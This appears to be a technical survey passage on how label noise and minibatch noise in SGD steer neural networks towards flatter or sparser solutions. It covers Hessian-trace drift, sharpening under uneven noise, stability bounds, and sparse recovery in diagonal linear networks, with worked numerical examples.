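If both outputs are equally noisy, φ = 1 and the two weights are equal. If output 2 is much cleaner, the outgoing weight must be much larger than the incoming one. With a noise variance of 0.01, the balanced weights are about 0.38 for w₂ and 2.7 for u₂.

Uneven label noise can make SGD's solution arbitrarily sharp, even though the network computes the same function throughout. For this network, the formula in *Neural Thermodynamics* gives a Hessian trace of 8 when the noise is equal, which is the lowest value any solution can have. The trace at the noise-balanced solution rises to about 18.7 at φ = 0.01 and about 146 at φ = 0.0001. The flattest solution still has a trace of 8, because it does not depend on the label noise.

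This is consistent with the theorem, covered in the next section, that label noise favours flat solutions. The theorem relies on the noise covariance being proportional to the Hessian, which is true when label noise has the same variance in every output, but not otherwise. With equal label noise, *Neural Thermodynamics* also finds that SGD reaches the flattest solution of a two-layer linear network. Even then, the layers' norms are unequal at that solution if the inputs are uneven.

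Experiments support the dependence on data. In two-layer linear networks, Ziyin and colleagues found that the layers reached equal norms only when all input directions had the same variance. SGD moved to a sharper or flatter solution depending on the data. GD with weight decay always ended with balanced norms, so SGD noise is not simply a form of weight decay, although the two-weight model might suggest that it is. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin and colleagues varied the label noise and found that sharpness, measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue, fell as the noise became more even. A deep nonlinear network showed the same trend.

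The 2024 paper concludes from such results that there is "no causal relationship" between SGD training and sharpness. This goes too far, because the noise in these models causes the change in sharpness, and the direction of the change depends on the data. The results rule out only a general preference for flat solutions.

Whether training flattens a network also depends on where it starts, because the equilibrium does not change with the starting point. Ziyin and colleagues compared two standard ways of drawing the initial weights. Kaiming initialisation usually starts a two-layer linear network at a sharper point than the equilibrium, so SGD flattens it. Xavier initialisation starts it slightly below the equilibrium's sharpness, so SGD sharpens it a little. This may help to explain warmup, which means beginning with small steps and increasing them later. When they factorised a rank-one matrix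 from a Kaiming start, SGD diverged with a step size of 0.008 from the beginning. It remained stable when it first took 5,000 steps at 0.001, because by then the noise had moved the weights to a flatter point.

The theory is less complete when noise sharpens a network. In one such run, *Neural Thermodynamics* reports that sharpness first fell and then rose while the gradient term kept decreasing, as the theory predicts. Later, sharpness and the gradient term both rose, which the modified loss cannot explain at first order in the step size. Ziyin and colleagues attribute this stage to higher-order effects of the step size, which grow as the loss becomes sharper.

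## Why label noise moves a trained model towards flatter minima

The two-weight model becomes balanced because of its rescaling symmetry. Label noise can also move weights between minima that no rescaling connects, as long as those minima form a valley whose walls are steeper in some places than in others.

### How jitter across a valley becomes drift along it

A simple example is the model f = q√(1 + p²), with weights p and q, trained on a single example with label 0. Its loss is ½(1 + p²)q², which is zero whenever q = 0, so the minima form a straight valley along the p-axis. The curvature across the valley is λ = 1 + p², which is also the Hessian trace on the valley floor. The flattest minimum is therefore at p = 0.

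Suppose training starts on the floor at p = 1, with step size η = 0.1 and fresh label noise e of standard deviation s = 0.5. One step gives

q′ = (1 − ηλ)q + ηe√λ

p′ = p − ηpq² + ηepq/√λ

The noise pushes q off the floor, and the slope pulls it back. As in the two-weight model, the variance of q settles within a few multiples of the time 1/(ηλ), here five steps. It settles at ηs²/(2 − ηλ), or about 0.014, so q is typically about 0.12 from the floor, on either side.

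The term −ηpq² then moves p towards 0 whether q is positive or negative, because q is squared. At a given distance from the floor, the walls are lower where the valley is wider, so the downhill direction on either wall tilts towards the wide end. The pulls across the valley cancel over time, but those along it add up, averaging 0.0014 per step at p = 1. The remaining term in p′ is about three times as large in a typical step, but its sign is random, and over 500 steps such terms typically add up to less than 0.1. In about as many steps, the steady push takes p from 1 to 0.5, which lowers the curvature from 2 to 1.25.

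The calculation carries over to any smooth model with squared loss. Let δ be the displacement from a point on the valley floor, and write τ = ηs²/B for the strength of the label noise at batch size B. To first order,

δ′ = (I − ηH)δ + noise with covariance ητH

In a direction with curvature λ, the variance of δ settles at τ/(2 − ηλ). For small steps, this is about τ/2 in every curved direction, because higher curvature increases the noise and the restoring force in the same proportion. Flat directions have neither noise nor a restoring force.

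Now consider the gradient in a direction v along the valley. It has no first-order term, because the loss has no curvature along v. The second-order term is ½δᵀ(∂ᵥH)δ, where ∂ᵥH is a third derivative of the loss that measures how the curvature changes along v. Averaging over a spread of τ/2 turns it into (τ/4)∂ᵥ tr H, so the average move per step is

−(η²s²/4B) × (slope of tr H along the valley)

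The jitter has size √η, so the push, which depends on the jitter's square, scales with η. The update multiplies the push by η again, so each step moves the weights by about η², and covering a fixed distance takes on the order of 1/η² steps. In the example, where η = 0.01, the jitter settles in about 50 steps, but halving p takes about 55,000. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* gives the same two time scales for SGD and Adam in general, roughly 1/η steps to reach the valley and then 1/η² steps to move along it.

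### From a local result to a regularised loss

*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof that label noise has this effect. An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process is random jitter with a pull back to the centre. The theorem covers networks of any depth and layout with bounded derivatives up to third order. Suppose training starts within η^0.5 of an interpolating solution where the trace has a non-zero slope along the valley. After η^−1.6 steps, with high probability, the weights have moved away by at least a constant times η^0.4, and the trace has fallen by a similar amount. If the slope is zero, the weights stay within η^0.44 throughout.

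These exponents agree with the drift, since η^−1.6 steps of size η² cover a distance of η^0.4. They also make the result very local. At η = 0.0001, ignoring constants, 2.5 million steps guarantee a movement of only 0.025. The theorem also applies equally to the points of lowest and highest trace in a valley, because the slope of the trace along the valley is zero at both.

The experiments went much further than the theorem. In the two-weight model, every point in the valley computes the same function, but in other models a valley can contain different functions that agree only on the training data. Blanc and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to fit 12 points in the plane. The fitted curves varied widely with the starting weights when there was no label noise, but with label noise they came close to the simplest curve through the points, which switches between bending upwards and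 downwards as few times as the data allow. Training only one layer removed the effect, as expected for a model that is linear in its trained weights.

They also tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. The training error fell quickly to zero with or without label noise. The test error stayed high without label noise, but fell to zero with it, on the slower 1/η² time scale. In this problem a lower Hessian trace means a smaller sum of singular values, which favours low rank, so the flatter solution was also the correct one.

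Damian and colleagues joined many local stretches of training into a single guarantee. They compare SGD with a reference path, which is gradient descent on the regularised loss L + τR, and show that SGD stays near this path apart from jitter with mean zero. When the errors have built up, the proof chooses a new reference point and starts again. Each stretch lowers the regularised loss by at least a fixed amount, which limits how many stretches there can be. The regulariser is

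R = −(1/2η) tr log(I − ηH/2)

or the sum of −(1/2η) log(1 − ηλ/2) over the eigenvalues λ of the Hessian. It comes from keeping the full spread τ/(2 − ηλ) instead of rounding it to τ/2. For small steps R is close to a quarter of the trace, but it penalises large eigenvalues much more heavily. The table gives values for a step size of 0.1, at which no minimum with an eigenvalue above 20 is stable.

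| Eigenvalue λ | Linear approximation λ/4 | Penalty in R | Slope of the penalty (0.25 in the linear approximation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 2.5 |
| 19.8 | 4.95 | 23.0 | 25 |

The slope sets the strength of the push to reduce an eigenvalue, so the push is nine times as strong for an eigenvalue of 18 as for an eigenvalue of 2. Close to the stability limit, the largest eigenvalue dominates R. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights, also penalises the largest eigenvalue. For two-layer linear networks, Zhang and colleagues find that the principles behind label noise also apply to SAM.

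The theorem of Damian and colleagues rests on four main assumptions:

- The model's outputs and their first and second derivatives change at a bounded rate.
- The step size stays below 2/ℓ by a fixed margin, where ℓ is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of G, which equals the Hessian at interpolation.
- Near the minima, the loss is at most a constant times ‖∇L‖^(1+δ), for some δ between 0 and ½. This rules out regions where the loss is positive but almost level.
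- Interpolation is possible, and training starts very close to a point with almost no loss.

Under these conditions, and for small enough τ, SGD comes within a chosen distance of a point where the gradient of L/τ + R is close to zero. The division by τ matters because the regulariser has so little weight in L + τR that every minimum of L is almost stationary, which would make the result trivial. SGD is not guaranteed to stay near the point it reaches, and that point may be a saddle. The bound on the number of steps also grows faster than 1/η² as η shrinks. With δ = ½ and fixed noise and batch size, it grows like η^−2.5, up to logarithmic factors.

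Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one. This multiplies the effective step size, and therefore τ, by 1/(1 − β), which is 10 at the common setting of β = 0.9. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* cites a proof that SGD follows the same slow equation with or without momentum.

The result also covers binary classification with randomly flipped labels. With logistic loss, clean labels would drive the model's outputs towards infinity. Flipping each label with probability p gives the outputs a finite target, log((1 − p)/p), which is about 1.39 for p = 0.2. At that target the noise covariance is again proportional to the Hessian, so the same drift follows.

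### How the shape of the noise changes the drift

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, analyse SGD without reference points and allow any noise covariance. They define Φ(θ) as the minimum that noiseless gradient flow would reach from weights θ. The gradient's pull towards the minima doesn't change Φ, so tracking Φ instead of θ removes this fast motion. They then rescale time so that one unit equals 1/η² steps, and let the learning rate η go to zero.

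In the limit, the weights follow a stochastic differential equation on the valley floor. Noise along the valley survives as random motion, and noise across it turns into drift. Any correlation between the two adds a further drift. Label noise has no component along the valley, so its limit is deterministic:

dθ/dt = −(s²/4B) × (gradient of tr H along the valley)

When the noise has equal size in every direction, the weights wander randomly along the valley but also drift towards a lower sum of the logarithms of the non-zero eigenvalues. This drift can oppose the one from label noise, which lowers the trace. Suppose one end of a valley has eigenvalues 1 and 100, and the other has 20 and 20. The traces are 101 and 40, so label noise pushes the weights towards the second end. The sums of logarithms are 4.6 and 6.0, so equal noise pushes them towards the first.

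The reason is that noise of equal size in every direction spreads the weights most where the restoring pull is weakest, and the directions with the most spread have the most influence on the drift. The table extends the calculation to a third kind of noise, assuming small steps and a constant of proportionality that stays the same along the valley.

| Noise covariance | Variance of the jitter at curvature λ | Quantity the drift lowers |
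|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | proportional to 1/λ | sum of log λ |
| Proportional to H (label noise) | the same for every λ | sum of λ, the trace |
| Proportional to H² | proportional to λ | sum of λ² |

Minibatch noise lies between the last two rows. In their comparison of noise and curvature, Zhang and colleagues derive a covariance proportional to the average of the squared Hessians of single examples, which explains why their measured exponents lie between 1 and 2. But minibatch noise shrinks as the loss falls, so its size is far from constant.

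### When no fixed regulariser exists

Minibatch noise vanishes at zero loss, so SGD on clean data stays at the first point where it fits all the training data. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier, 2024) ranks types of noise, including this one, by how fast they move the weights along the valley. Dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, and DropConnect, which deletes random weights, change the average loss, as perturbed GD does. They move the weights in about 1/(ησ²) steps, where η is the learning rate and σ² is the noise variance. Label noise acts only through jitter, which takes about 1/(η²σ²) steps. With η = 0.1 and σ² = 0.01, dropout and DropConnect take about 1,000 steps and label noise takes about 10,000. Minibatch noise produces no movement on either time scale, and adding it to dropout or label noise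 leaves their regularisers unchanged.

The regulariser also depends on the kind of noise. On the valley floor, the DropConnect penalty is the total rise in loss from deleting each weight in turn. It therefore favours solutions whose loss rises little when any single weight is deleted, which is different from having a low Hessian trace.

These results for minibatch noise assume that the model can fit the data. Blanc and colleagues point out that training with label noise of ±a is equivalent to running ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every example twice, once with its label raised by a and once with it lowered by a. Minibatch noise on contradictory data can therefore produce the same drift as label noise.

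With a general noise covariance, there may be no single regulariser that applies throughout training. Damian and colleagues show that near any one minimum, SGD still lowers a weighted sum of curvatures, with weights set by the spread of the jitter. But that spread changes from place to place, so the sum that SGD lowers also changes as training proceeds.

Damian and colleagues give an example in which the weights appear never to settle. The model has six weights, x, y and z₁ to z₄, and 13 training examples, all with the label 0. One example keeps x and y on the circle x² + y² = 1. Eight others form pairs whose outputs cannot both be zero, such as (1 − y)z₁ − 1 and (1 − y)z₁ + 1. SGD therefore keeps moving the z weights back and forth, by amounts that depend on x and y. At (1, 0) this movement pushes y up, and by (0, 1) different z weights are moving most, which pushes x down. In simulation,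 x and y kept going round the circle, though the paper does not prove that they do so forever. No quantity that depends only on the weights can fall steadily around a closed loop, so no fixed regulariser can describe this motion.

The modified loss from the previous section does not predict this cycle, because it leaves out the shape of the jitter. It adds a penalty on the average squared length of the batch gradient, which is the same everywhere on this circle because the squared gradients of the 13 examples always sum to 8 + 4(x² + y²) = 12. The modified loss therefore predicts no movement. The two approaches agree on where the drift stops when the valley comes entirely from symmetries like rescaling.

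The contradictory pairs amount to label noise on some outputs and none on others. Such uneven noise can make SGD's solution sharper, as in the two-output network of the previous section. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, point out that earlier theorems on label noise don't cover this case because they allow only one output. They use the modified loss to solve linear networks of any depth. For a deep network with two outputs whose noise levels are very unequal, the Hessian trace exceeds its minimum by a factor that is roughly proportional to the ratio of the two noise standard deviations and depends little on depth.

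Xu and colleagues also tested the cause by switching from SGD to full-batch GD partway through a run with uneven noise, and the sharpening stopped. Fully connected networks, recurrent networks and transformers ended at sharper solutions as the noise became more uneven, in both regression and classification. Xu and colleagues suggest that language models may sharpen for this reason, because common words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs. They did not test this on language data in these experiments.

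### Step size, training time and starting point

All these drift theorems restrict the step size. Li and colleagues' result holds only as the step size goes to zero. Damian and colleagues allow larger steps but need a margin below the stability limit, and neural networks often train close to that limit. Damian and colleagues suggest that the steep penalty in R may keep the sharpness down near the limit, but their theorem does not cover that case.

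The drift can also be so slow that training ends long before the network reaches the flattest part of its valley. It takes a number of steps proportional to B/(η²s²). In the valley example, increasing the batch size from 1 to 256 would lengthen the time to halve p from about 510 steps to about 130,000. Many training schedules also cut the step size near the end, and a tenfold cut slows the drift a hundredfold.

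The theorems also assume that training starts at or near a valley, so they don't determine which valley it reaches first. Damian and colleagues consider starting near zero loss a mild assumption because very wide networks can fit their data in the lazy regime. The weights then stay in the same connected valley, because SGD with a small learning rate η would need a number of steps exponential in 1/η to cross a barrier into another. Training may therefore lower the trace within one valley even though a much flatter solution exists in another.

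The smoothness conditions exclude ReLU networks, even though Blanc and colleagues observed the effect in them. Li and colleagues also assume that the Hessian has the same number of non-zero eigenvalues all along the valley, which fails where valleys cross. For one sparse-regression model, they prove the stronger result that the drift finds the global minimum of the regulariser. The next section covers that result.

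### Minibatch noise can make sharp minima unstable

The argument is different for clean data and finite steps. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, ask whether SGD stays near an interpolating solution after a small displacement. Any displacement that raises the loss makes the minibatch gradients noisy again. For a single example, the noise covariance is roughly 2L·H, so the noise grows with the loss L and is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

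Near the solution, the noise from one step adds (η²/2B)·tr(HC) to the expected loss, where C is the single-example covariance. Substituting 2L·H for C gives

expected loss after a step ≥ (η²/B)·‖H‖²·L

Here ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If the factor in front of L is above 1, the expected loss grows exponentially, so a stable solution must satisfy ‖H‖ ≤ √B/η. Real noise only partly follows the Hessian, and for it the bound becomes √(B/μ)/η, where μ measures how strongly the noise aligns with the curvature. In the ideal case, μ equals 1.

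Suppose a minimum's Hessian has 100 eigenvalues equal to 2, and η = 0.1. Full-batch GD is stable there because every eigenvalue is below the limit of 20. SGD with a batch of one and μ = 1 is stable only if the Hessian's Frobenius norm is at most 10, and here it is 20. The expected loss therefore grows at least fourfold per step, enough to go from one millionth to 1 in ten steps. A batch of 16 raises the limit on the norm to 40, so SGD may then be stable at this minimum.

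The effect of the noise on the loss depends heavily on the noise's alignment. If the same total noise were spread evenly over a network's million weights, nearly all of it would go into flat directions, where it has no effect on the loss, and one step would add only 0.0004 times the loss instead of four times. The effect also depends on the noise growing with the loss. With noise of bounded size, and steps at which GD is stable, the expected loss can rise only linearly.

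Wu and colleagues prove that μ is at least 1 for linear networks with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. In a convolutional network, the measured μ fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the number of weights grew more than a hundredfold. They also trained several small models with full-batch GD until each settled in a sharp minimum, then switched to SGD with the same step size. Within about ten steps, SGD left the minimum for a region of high loss. In larger image classifiers, the bound on the Frobenius norm held, and for some networks it was close to the measured value.

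This argument excludes some minima but does not rank the rest, so it does not explain why SGD would reach the flattest of the stable ones. It also treats the model as linear near the solution and uses the expected loss, which a few extreme runs can dominate. Finally, it limits the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, whereas the drift reduces the trace. When Wu and colleagues enlarged their networks, the Frobenius norm barely changed but the trace rose considerably.

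### Designing the bias in advance

Two papers from 2026 analyse the geometry of the noise and the model's symmetries instead of the curvature of the loss. In *On the implicit regularization of Langevin dynamics with projected noise*, Menon, Stromme and Vacher (2026) study continuous-time training in which the noise has different strengths along and across an orbit, a set of weight settings that a symmetry makes equivalent. They prove that this noise pushes the weights towards orbits of small volume. The theorem requires symmetries that preserve distances, such as rotations, so it doesn't cover rescaling.

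Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, reverse the usual question. They choose the solutions they want and then build a model that noisy training will steer towards them. To favour the values −1 and +1, they replace each ordinary weight with

½v(3u² − v² + 3)

where u and v are the numbers that training adjusts. This expression equals 1 at (u, v) = (0, 1) and −1 at (0, −1), and at both points small changes in u and v leave it unchanged to first order. Gradient flow conserves the quantity u(u² − 3v² + 3). With finite steps and fresh label noise, that quantity shrinks towards zero, under conditions that the paper spells out, and v approaches 1 or −1.

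The drift towards a lower Hessian trace leads to the same place. If every weight is exactly 1 or −1, the output gradient is zero for every example. The trace is then zero, its lowest possible value, and label noise no longer moves the weights.

Aladrah and colleagues tested the design on a physics problem with 1,770 unknown couplings, each equal to 1 or −1, between pairs of spins, and only 1,062 measurements. They added fresh noise to the targets at every step and trained for 300,000 steps. Over ten runs, the summed error across the couplings averaged about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Ordinary regression, without added noise, had a summed error of about 893, or 0.5 per coupling. A model with an explicit penalty favouring 1 and −1 also recovered the couplings almost perfectly, so the designed model's advantage was that it needed no penalty. All ten runs used the same set of couplings, and the researchers tuned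 every method against the true answers. They also knew beforehand that the couplings were binary, and the design builds in that information.

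## Sparse solutions in linear models trained with noise

In linear regression, noise can change the predictions as well as the weights if each coefficient is a square or a product of trained weights. Researchers use this model to study when noisy training finds a sparse solution, one with only a few nonzero coefficients.

The model predicts a label from d inputs as f(x) = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d. Plain regression trains the coefficients β directly, while the squared version sets βₖ = vₖ² and trains v. Squaring rules out negative coefficients, so many papers use βₖ = uₖ² − vₖ² or the equivalent product uₖvₖ instead. The product version is called a diagonal linear network because it is a two-layer linear network with diagonal weight matrices. When there are fewer training examples than inputs, many coefficient vectors fit the training data exactly but give different predictions on new data.

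### Why random multiplication shrinks a weight

For the loss ¼(f − y)², the gradient with respect to vₖ is (f − y)xₖvₖ. It contains the weight itself as a factor, which the gradient in plain regression does not. A training step with a label disturbance e therefore multiplies each weight by a random number:

vₖ′ = vₖ · (1 − η(f − y − e)xₖ)

When the model fits the clean labels exactly, each step multiplies the weight by 1 + ηexₖ. With a step size of 0.1, disturbances of ±1 and xₖ = 1, this factor is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. Its average is 1, so the average weight over many runs stays the same. But one rise and one fall, in either order, multiply the weight by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. After 500 rises and 500 falls, a weight that started at 1 has shrunk to 0.0066. About one run in twenty ends above its starting point, and a few of these reach values large enough to keep the average at 1.

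HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove in *Shape Matters* that such a weight goes to zero. Their proof tracks the weight's square root, which gains less when the weight rises than it loses when the weight falls by the same amount. The average square root therefore drops, here by about 0.13% per step. Noise of a fixed size doesn't have this effect and only spreads the runs out.

In the full model, fitting the data counteracts this shrinkage. Random multiplication lowers log vₖ by about ½η²s²xₖ² per step, where s² is the variance of the label noise. As the coefficients shrink, the model misfits the training data, and the ordinary gradient raises the weights whose inputs correlate with the error. In the example, a weight holds its level only if the average of (y − f)xₖ reaches ½ηs², or 0.05. The inputs that determine the label can sustain that correlation, but weights on inputs that helped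 fit the training set by coincidence generally decay because their correlation is too weak.

The general drift towards flatter solutions also tends to produce sparse ones. At an exact fit, the Hessian trace of the squared model is proportional to the sum of hₖβₖ, where hₖ is the average of xₖ² over the training set. This is a weighted version of the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and solutions with a low ℓ₁ norm tend to be sparse. In plain regression, the Hessian depends only on the inputs, so every solution is equally flat and the drift cannot reduce the trace.

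### Recovering a sparse truth from a large start

HaoChen and colleagues study Gaussian inputs and a true weight vector in which r of the d entries equal 1 and the rest equal 0, with r much smaller than d. Every weight starts at the same value α, which can be large. From a large α, noiseless gradient descent trains in the lazy regime and stops at the exact fit whose coefficients are closest to the initial ones. This fit can be far from the true coefficients.

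With fresh label noise of ±s, about r² examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. HaoChen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 0.9, SGD brings every weight within a chosen error ε of its true value. The noise s must be at least of order α²d², and the step size follows a schedule with three stages:

1. For a few steps, the step size is of order 1/s. Noise dominates the gradient and shrinks every weight below 1/d, including the relevant ones.
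2. For about s² steps, the step size is of order 1/s². The relevant weights grow to within 0.1 of their true values, while the others keep shrinking.
3. For about s²/ε² steps, the step size is of order ε²/s². The remaining error falls to ε.

The first stage requires the enormous noise. Random multiplication shrinks the weights at a rate of order η²s² per step, but the gradient might enlarge them at a rate of up to ηα²d². The step size cannot be much larger than 1/s, or the random factors could become negative. At that step size, shrinkage is guaranteed to outpace this growth only if s is at least α²d².

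With d = 10,000, r = 10 and α = 1, this means adding noise of about 100 million to labels whose typical size is 3. The second stage would then take about 10¹⁶ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem shows that label noise can overcome a bad start, but its schedule is impractical. In a simulation with 100 inputs, both label noise and ordinary minibatch noise led to better predictions than Gaussian noise with the best variance the researchers found.

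The second theorem of HaoChen and colleagues partly explains the trouble with Gaussian noise. For small steps, gradient descent with added Gaussian noise should settle into a distribution over weights with density proportional to e^(−λL(v)), where λ is larger for weaker noise. They prove that when there are at least three times as many inputs as examples, this density usually has an infinite integral, whatever the noise level, so training has no proper stationary distribution. The proof assumes that every true coefficient is zero, which is the easiest possible target.

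The integral is infinite because the valley extends without limit. With so few examples, the coefficients can usually all increase at once without changing any training prediction, so the loss stays the same however far they move in that direction. The zero solution is the flattest, but the unlimited volume of only slightly sharper solutions outweighs that advantage.

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, by Li and colleagues, shows that label-noise SGD can recover a sparse truth without the enormous noise or the three stages. Each coefficient is written as uₖ² − vₖ², so it can have either sign, and the inputs are Gaussian or equal to ±1. If the truth has k non-zero coefficients, on the order of k ln d examples are enough. From almost any start, label-noise SGD with a small constant step size η comes within a chosen error of the truth in a number of steps proportional to 1/η².

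For k = 10 and d = 10,000, k ln d is about 92, ignoring constants, which is barely below the k² = 100 of the earlier theorem. With the same d and k = 100, k ln d is about 921 and k² is 10,000. Noiseless gradient descent in the lazy regime needs on the order of d examples. Li and colleagues prove that its expected test error with n Gaussian examples is at least (1 − n/d) times the error of a model that always predicts zero. With 92 examples, more than 99% of that error remains, and halving it takes at least 5,000 examples.

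This gap depends on the large initialization. From a very small initialization, noiseless gradient descent also favours solutions with a low ℓ₁ norm, so label noise helps by removing the dependence on the starting scale. Label noise does not outperform explicit methods. HaoChen and colleagues note that the Lasso, which is linear regression with an ℓ₁ penalty added to the objective, recovers the true solution from about r examples, up to logarithmic factors.

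The proof follows the drift along the set of weights that fit the data exactly, where the Hessian trace is proportional to the sum of hₖ(uₖ² + vₖ²). For a given coefficient βₖ = uₖ² − vₖ², the smallest possible value of uₖ² + vₖ² is |βₖ|, reached when uₖ or vₖ is zero. The flattest exact fit therefore has the lowest weighted ℓ₁ norm, and standard results on sparse recovery show that its coefficients are the true ones.

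Proving that the drift does not stop early is harder. Some weights are zero at every stopping point, and the valley floor is not smooth there, so the usual arguments fail. For every stopping point except the best one, Li and colleagues construct a quantity that rises along the drift near that point but equals minus infinity at the point itself, so the drift cannot end there. The theorem does not give a bound on how small the step size has to be.

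Adam may favour sparsity more strongly than SGD. Under label noise, it lowers the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries (see the section on balance). For inputs of ±1, those square roots are proportional to |uₖ| and |vₖ|, so Adam in effect lowers the sum of √|βₖ|. The coefficient pairs (1, 0) and (½, ½) have the same ℓ₁ norm, but the sum of square roots is 1 for the first and 1.41 for the second. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* therefore predicts that Adam will recover a sparse ground truth more efficiently than SGD.

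### Label noise as a Lasso penalty

Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, describe the outcome at realistic noise levels. They use the squared model, disturb all n labels at every step, and replace the discrete steps with an SDE. With τ = ηs²/n for the strength of the noise, each coefficient follows

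d log βₖ = (2cₖ − τhₖ)dt + random fluctuation

where cₖ is the average of (y − f)xₖ over the training set. The term τhₖ is the shrinkage from random multiplication. The whole bracket is minus the derivative, with respect to βₖ, of

(average of (f − y)²) + τ·(sum of hₖβₖ)

This is the objective of a weighted Lasso with penalty strength τ. The penalty appears even though the training loss does not contain one.

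A simple case shows what it does to the coefficients. If the inputs are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, then cₖ is the true coefficient minus the current one. A coefficient can fluctuate steadily only if its logarithm has no average drift, which puts its average at τ/2 below the true value. If that would be negative, the coefficient decays to zero. (Uncorrelated inputs require at least as many examples as inputs, so this case shows the shrinkage but not the choice among exact fits.)

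| Noise strength τ | True coefficient 1 | True coefficient 0.3 | True coefficient 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The general theorem covers models with more inputs than examples, provided some non-negative solution fits the data. If the noise is below one threshold, the irrelevant coefficients decay exponentially to zero, and the relevant ones fluctuate within about √τ of their Lasso values. If it is above a second, higher threshold, every coefficient goes to zero. For Gaussian inputs, the thresholds are roughly twice the smallest and twice the largest non-zero coefficient, or 0.6 and 2 in the table. The theorem gives no guarantee for noise between the two thresholds, where the Lasso itself may select the wrong inputs.

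As with the ordinary Lasso, recovery also requires that the irrelevant inputs not correlate too strongly with the relevant ones. Because of the weights hₖ, the sparse solution that noisy training finds also depends on the units of the inputs, unless the inputs are first rescaled to a common scale. Suppose there is one training example with inputs 1 and 2 and label 1. The coefficients (1, 0) and (0, ½) both fit it. The weighted penalty is 1² × 1 = 1 for the first and 2² × ½ = 2 for the second, so label noise leads to the first. An unweighted Lasso would select the second, because ½ is less than 1.

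Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues tested the theory on a problem with 40 examples, 100 input variables and four non-zero true coefficients. Without label noise, neither GD nor SGD recovered the true coefficients. With label noise, both recovered them to within about 0.0016 and behaved qualitatively alike. The noise had a standard deviation of only about 0.03, so the effect does not require the enormous disturbances that HaoChen and colleagues needed to prove their theorem.

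Weak noise, however, shrinks irrelevant coefficients slowly. At these settings, with a step size of 0.1, the equation above implies that reducing an irrelevant coefficient by a factor of e (about 2.7) takes roughly four million steps.

### Minibatch noise acts like a smaller start

Minibatch noise vanishes at an exact fit, so it can affect the choice of solution only while the loss is still falling. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, work out what it does in that time. They use βₖ = uₖ² − vₖ² and start every weight at α, so that all the coefficients start at zero. If ρ = f − y is the model's error on the example that SGD draws, one step gives

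uₖ′ = uₖ(1 − ηρxₖ)

vₖ′ = vₖ(1 + ηρxₖ)

When one weight grows by 10%, the other shrinks by 10%, so their product falls by 1%. In general, each step multiplies uₖvₖ by 1 − η²ρ²xₖ². Under gradient flow, the product instead stays at α².

The product matters because it records the starting scale, which determines which solution gradient flow reaches. From a small start, gradient flow finds the exact fit with the lowest ℓ₁ norm, which tends to be sparse. From a large start, it finds the one with the lowest ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of squares, which tends to spread the effect over many inputs. In between, it minimises the hyperbolic entropy, a function that changes gradually from one norm to the other as α grows.

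Pesme and colleagues prove that their SDE for SGD converges, with high probability, to the exact fit that minimises the same function with a smaller scale:

effective α for input k = α · exp(−2ηhₖ × total loss)

Here the total loss is the area under the curve of training loss over time. The slower the loss falls, the larger this area and the sparser the solution. If the exponent is −1, an initialization scale of 0.1 acts like 0.037. Doubling the area makes the exponent −2, and the same initialization acts like 0.014. The effective scale can't be calculated before training because it depends on the whole run.

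The experiments used 40 examples, 100 inputs and five non-zero coefficients. SGD had a lower validation loss than GD at the various starting scales, and of two SGD runs from the same start, the one with the larger total loss predicted better. To test the mechanism directly, Pesme and colleagues ran SGD from α = 0.01, calculated the effective scale from its loss curve, and then ran GD from that smaller scale. The two algorithms reached the same solution, so in this model a smaller starting scale can replace minibatch noise and give the same predictions.

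The benefit shrinks as the initial scale α grows. In the experiments, the total loss appeared to go to zero for very large α, which would leave SGD and GD with the same solution, although Pesme and colleagues did not prove this. Minibatch noise therefore strengthens a preference for sparsity but does not seem to produce a sparse solution from a lazy start, as label noise can. Adding fresh label noise to SGD increases the loss in the exponent by a quarter of the noise's variance, so the effective scale keeps falling even after the model fits the clean labels. The noise must eventually fade for the weights to settle.

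The theorem relies on an SDE that treats the noise as independent and equally large across training examples, which is only approximately true. Its proof also requires very small steps (the upper bound on the step size includes a factor of 1/400), whereas the experiments used the largest step size at which training still converged.

Large steps affect GD and SGD differently. Full-batch GD also shrinks the product uₖvₖ, by a factor of 1 − η²gₖ², where gₖ is the average of ρxₖ over the examples. For an irrelevant input most of this average cancels, so GD mainly shrinks the products of the relevant inputs. The smaller scale for those inputs penalizes the solution more for using them. SGD squares ρxₖ before averaging, so it shrinks all the products more evenly. This agrees with earlier theory, described in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette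 and colleagues, 2026), that large steps systematically help SGD in sparse regression but can harm GD.

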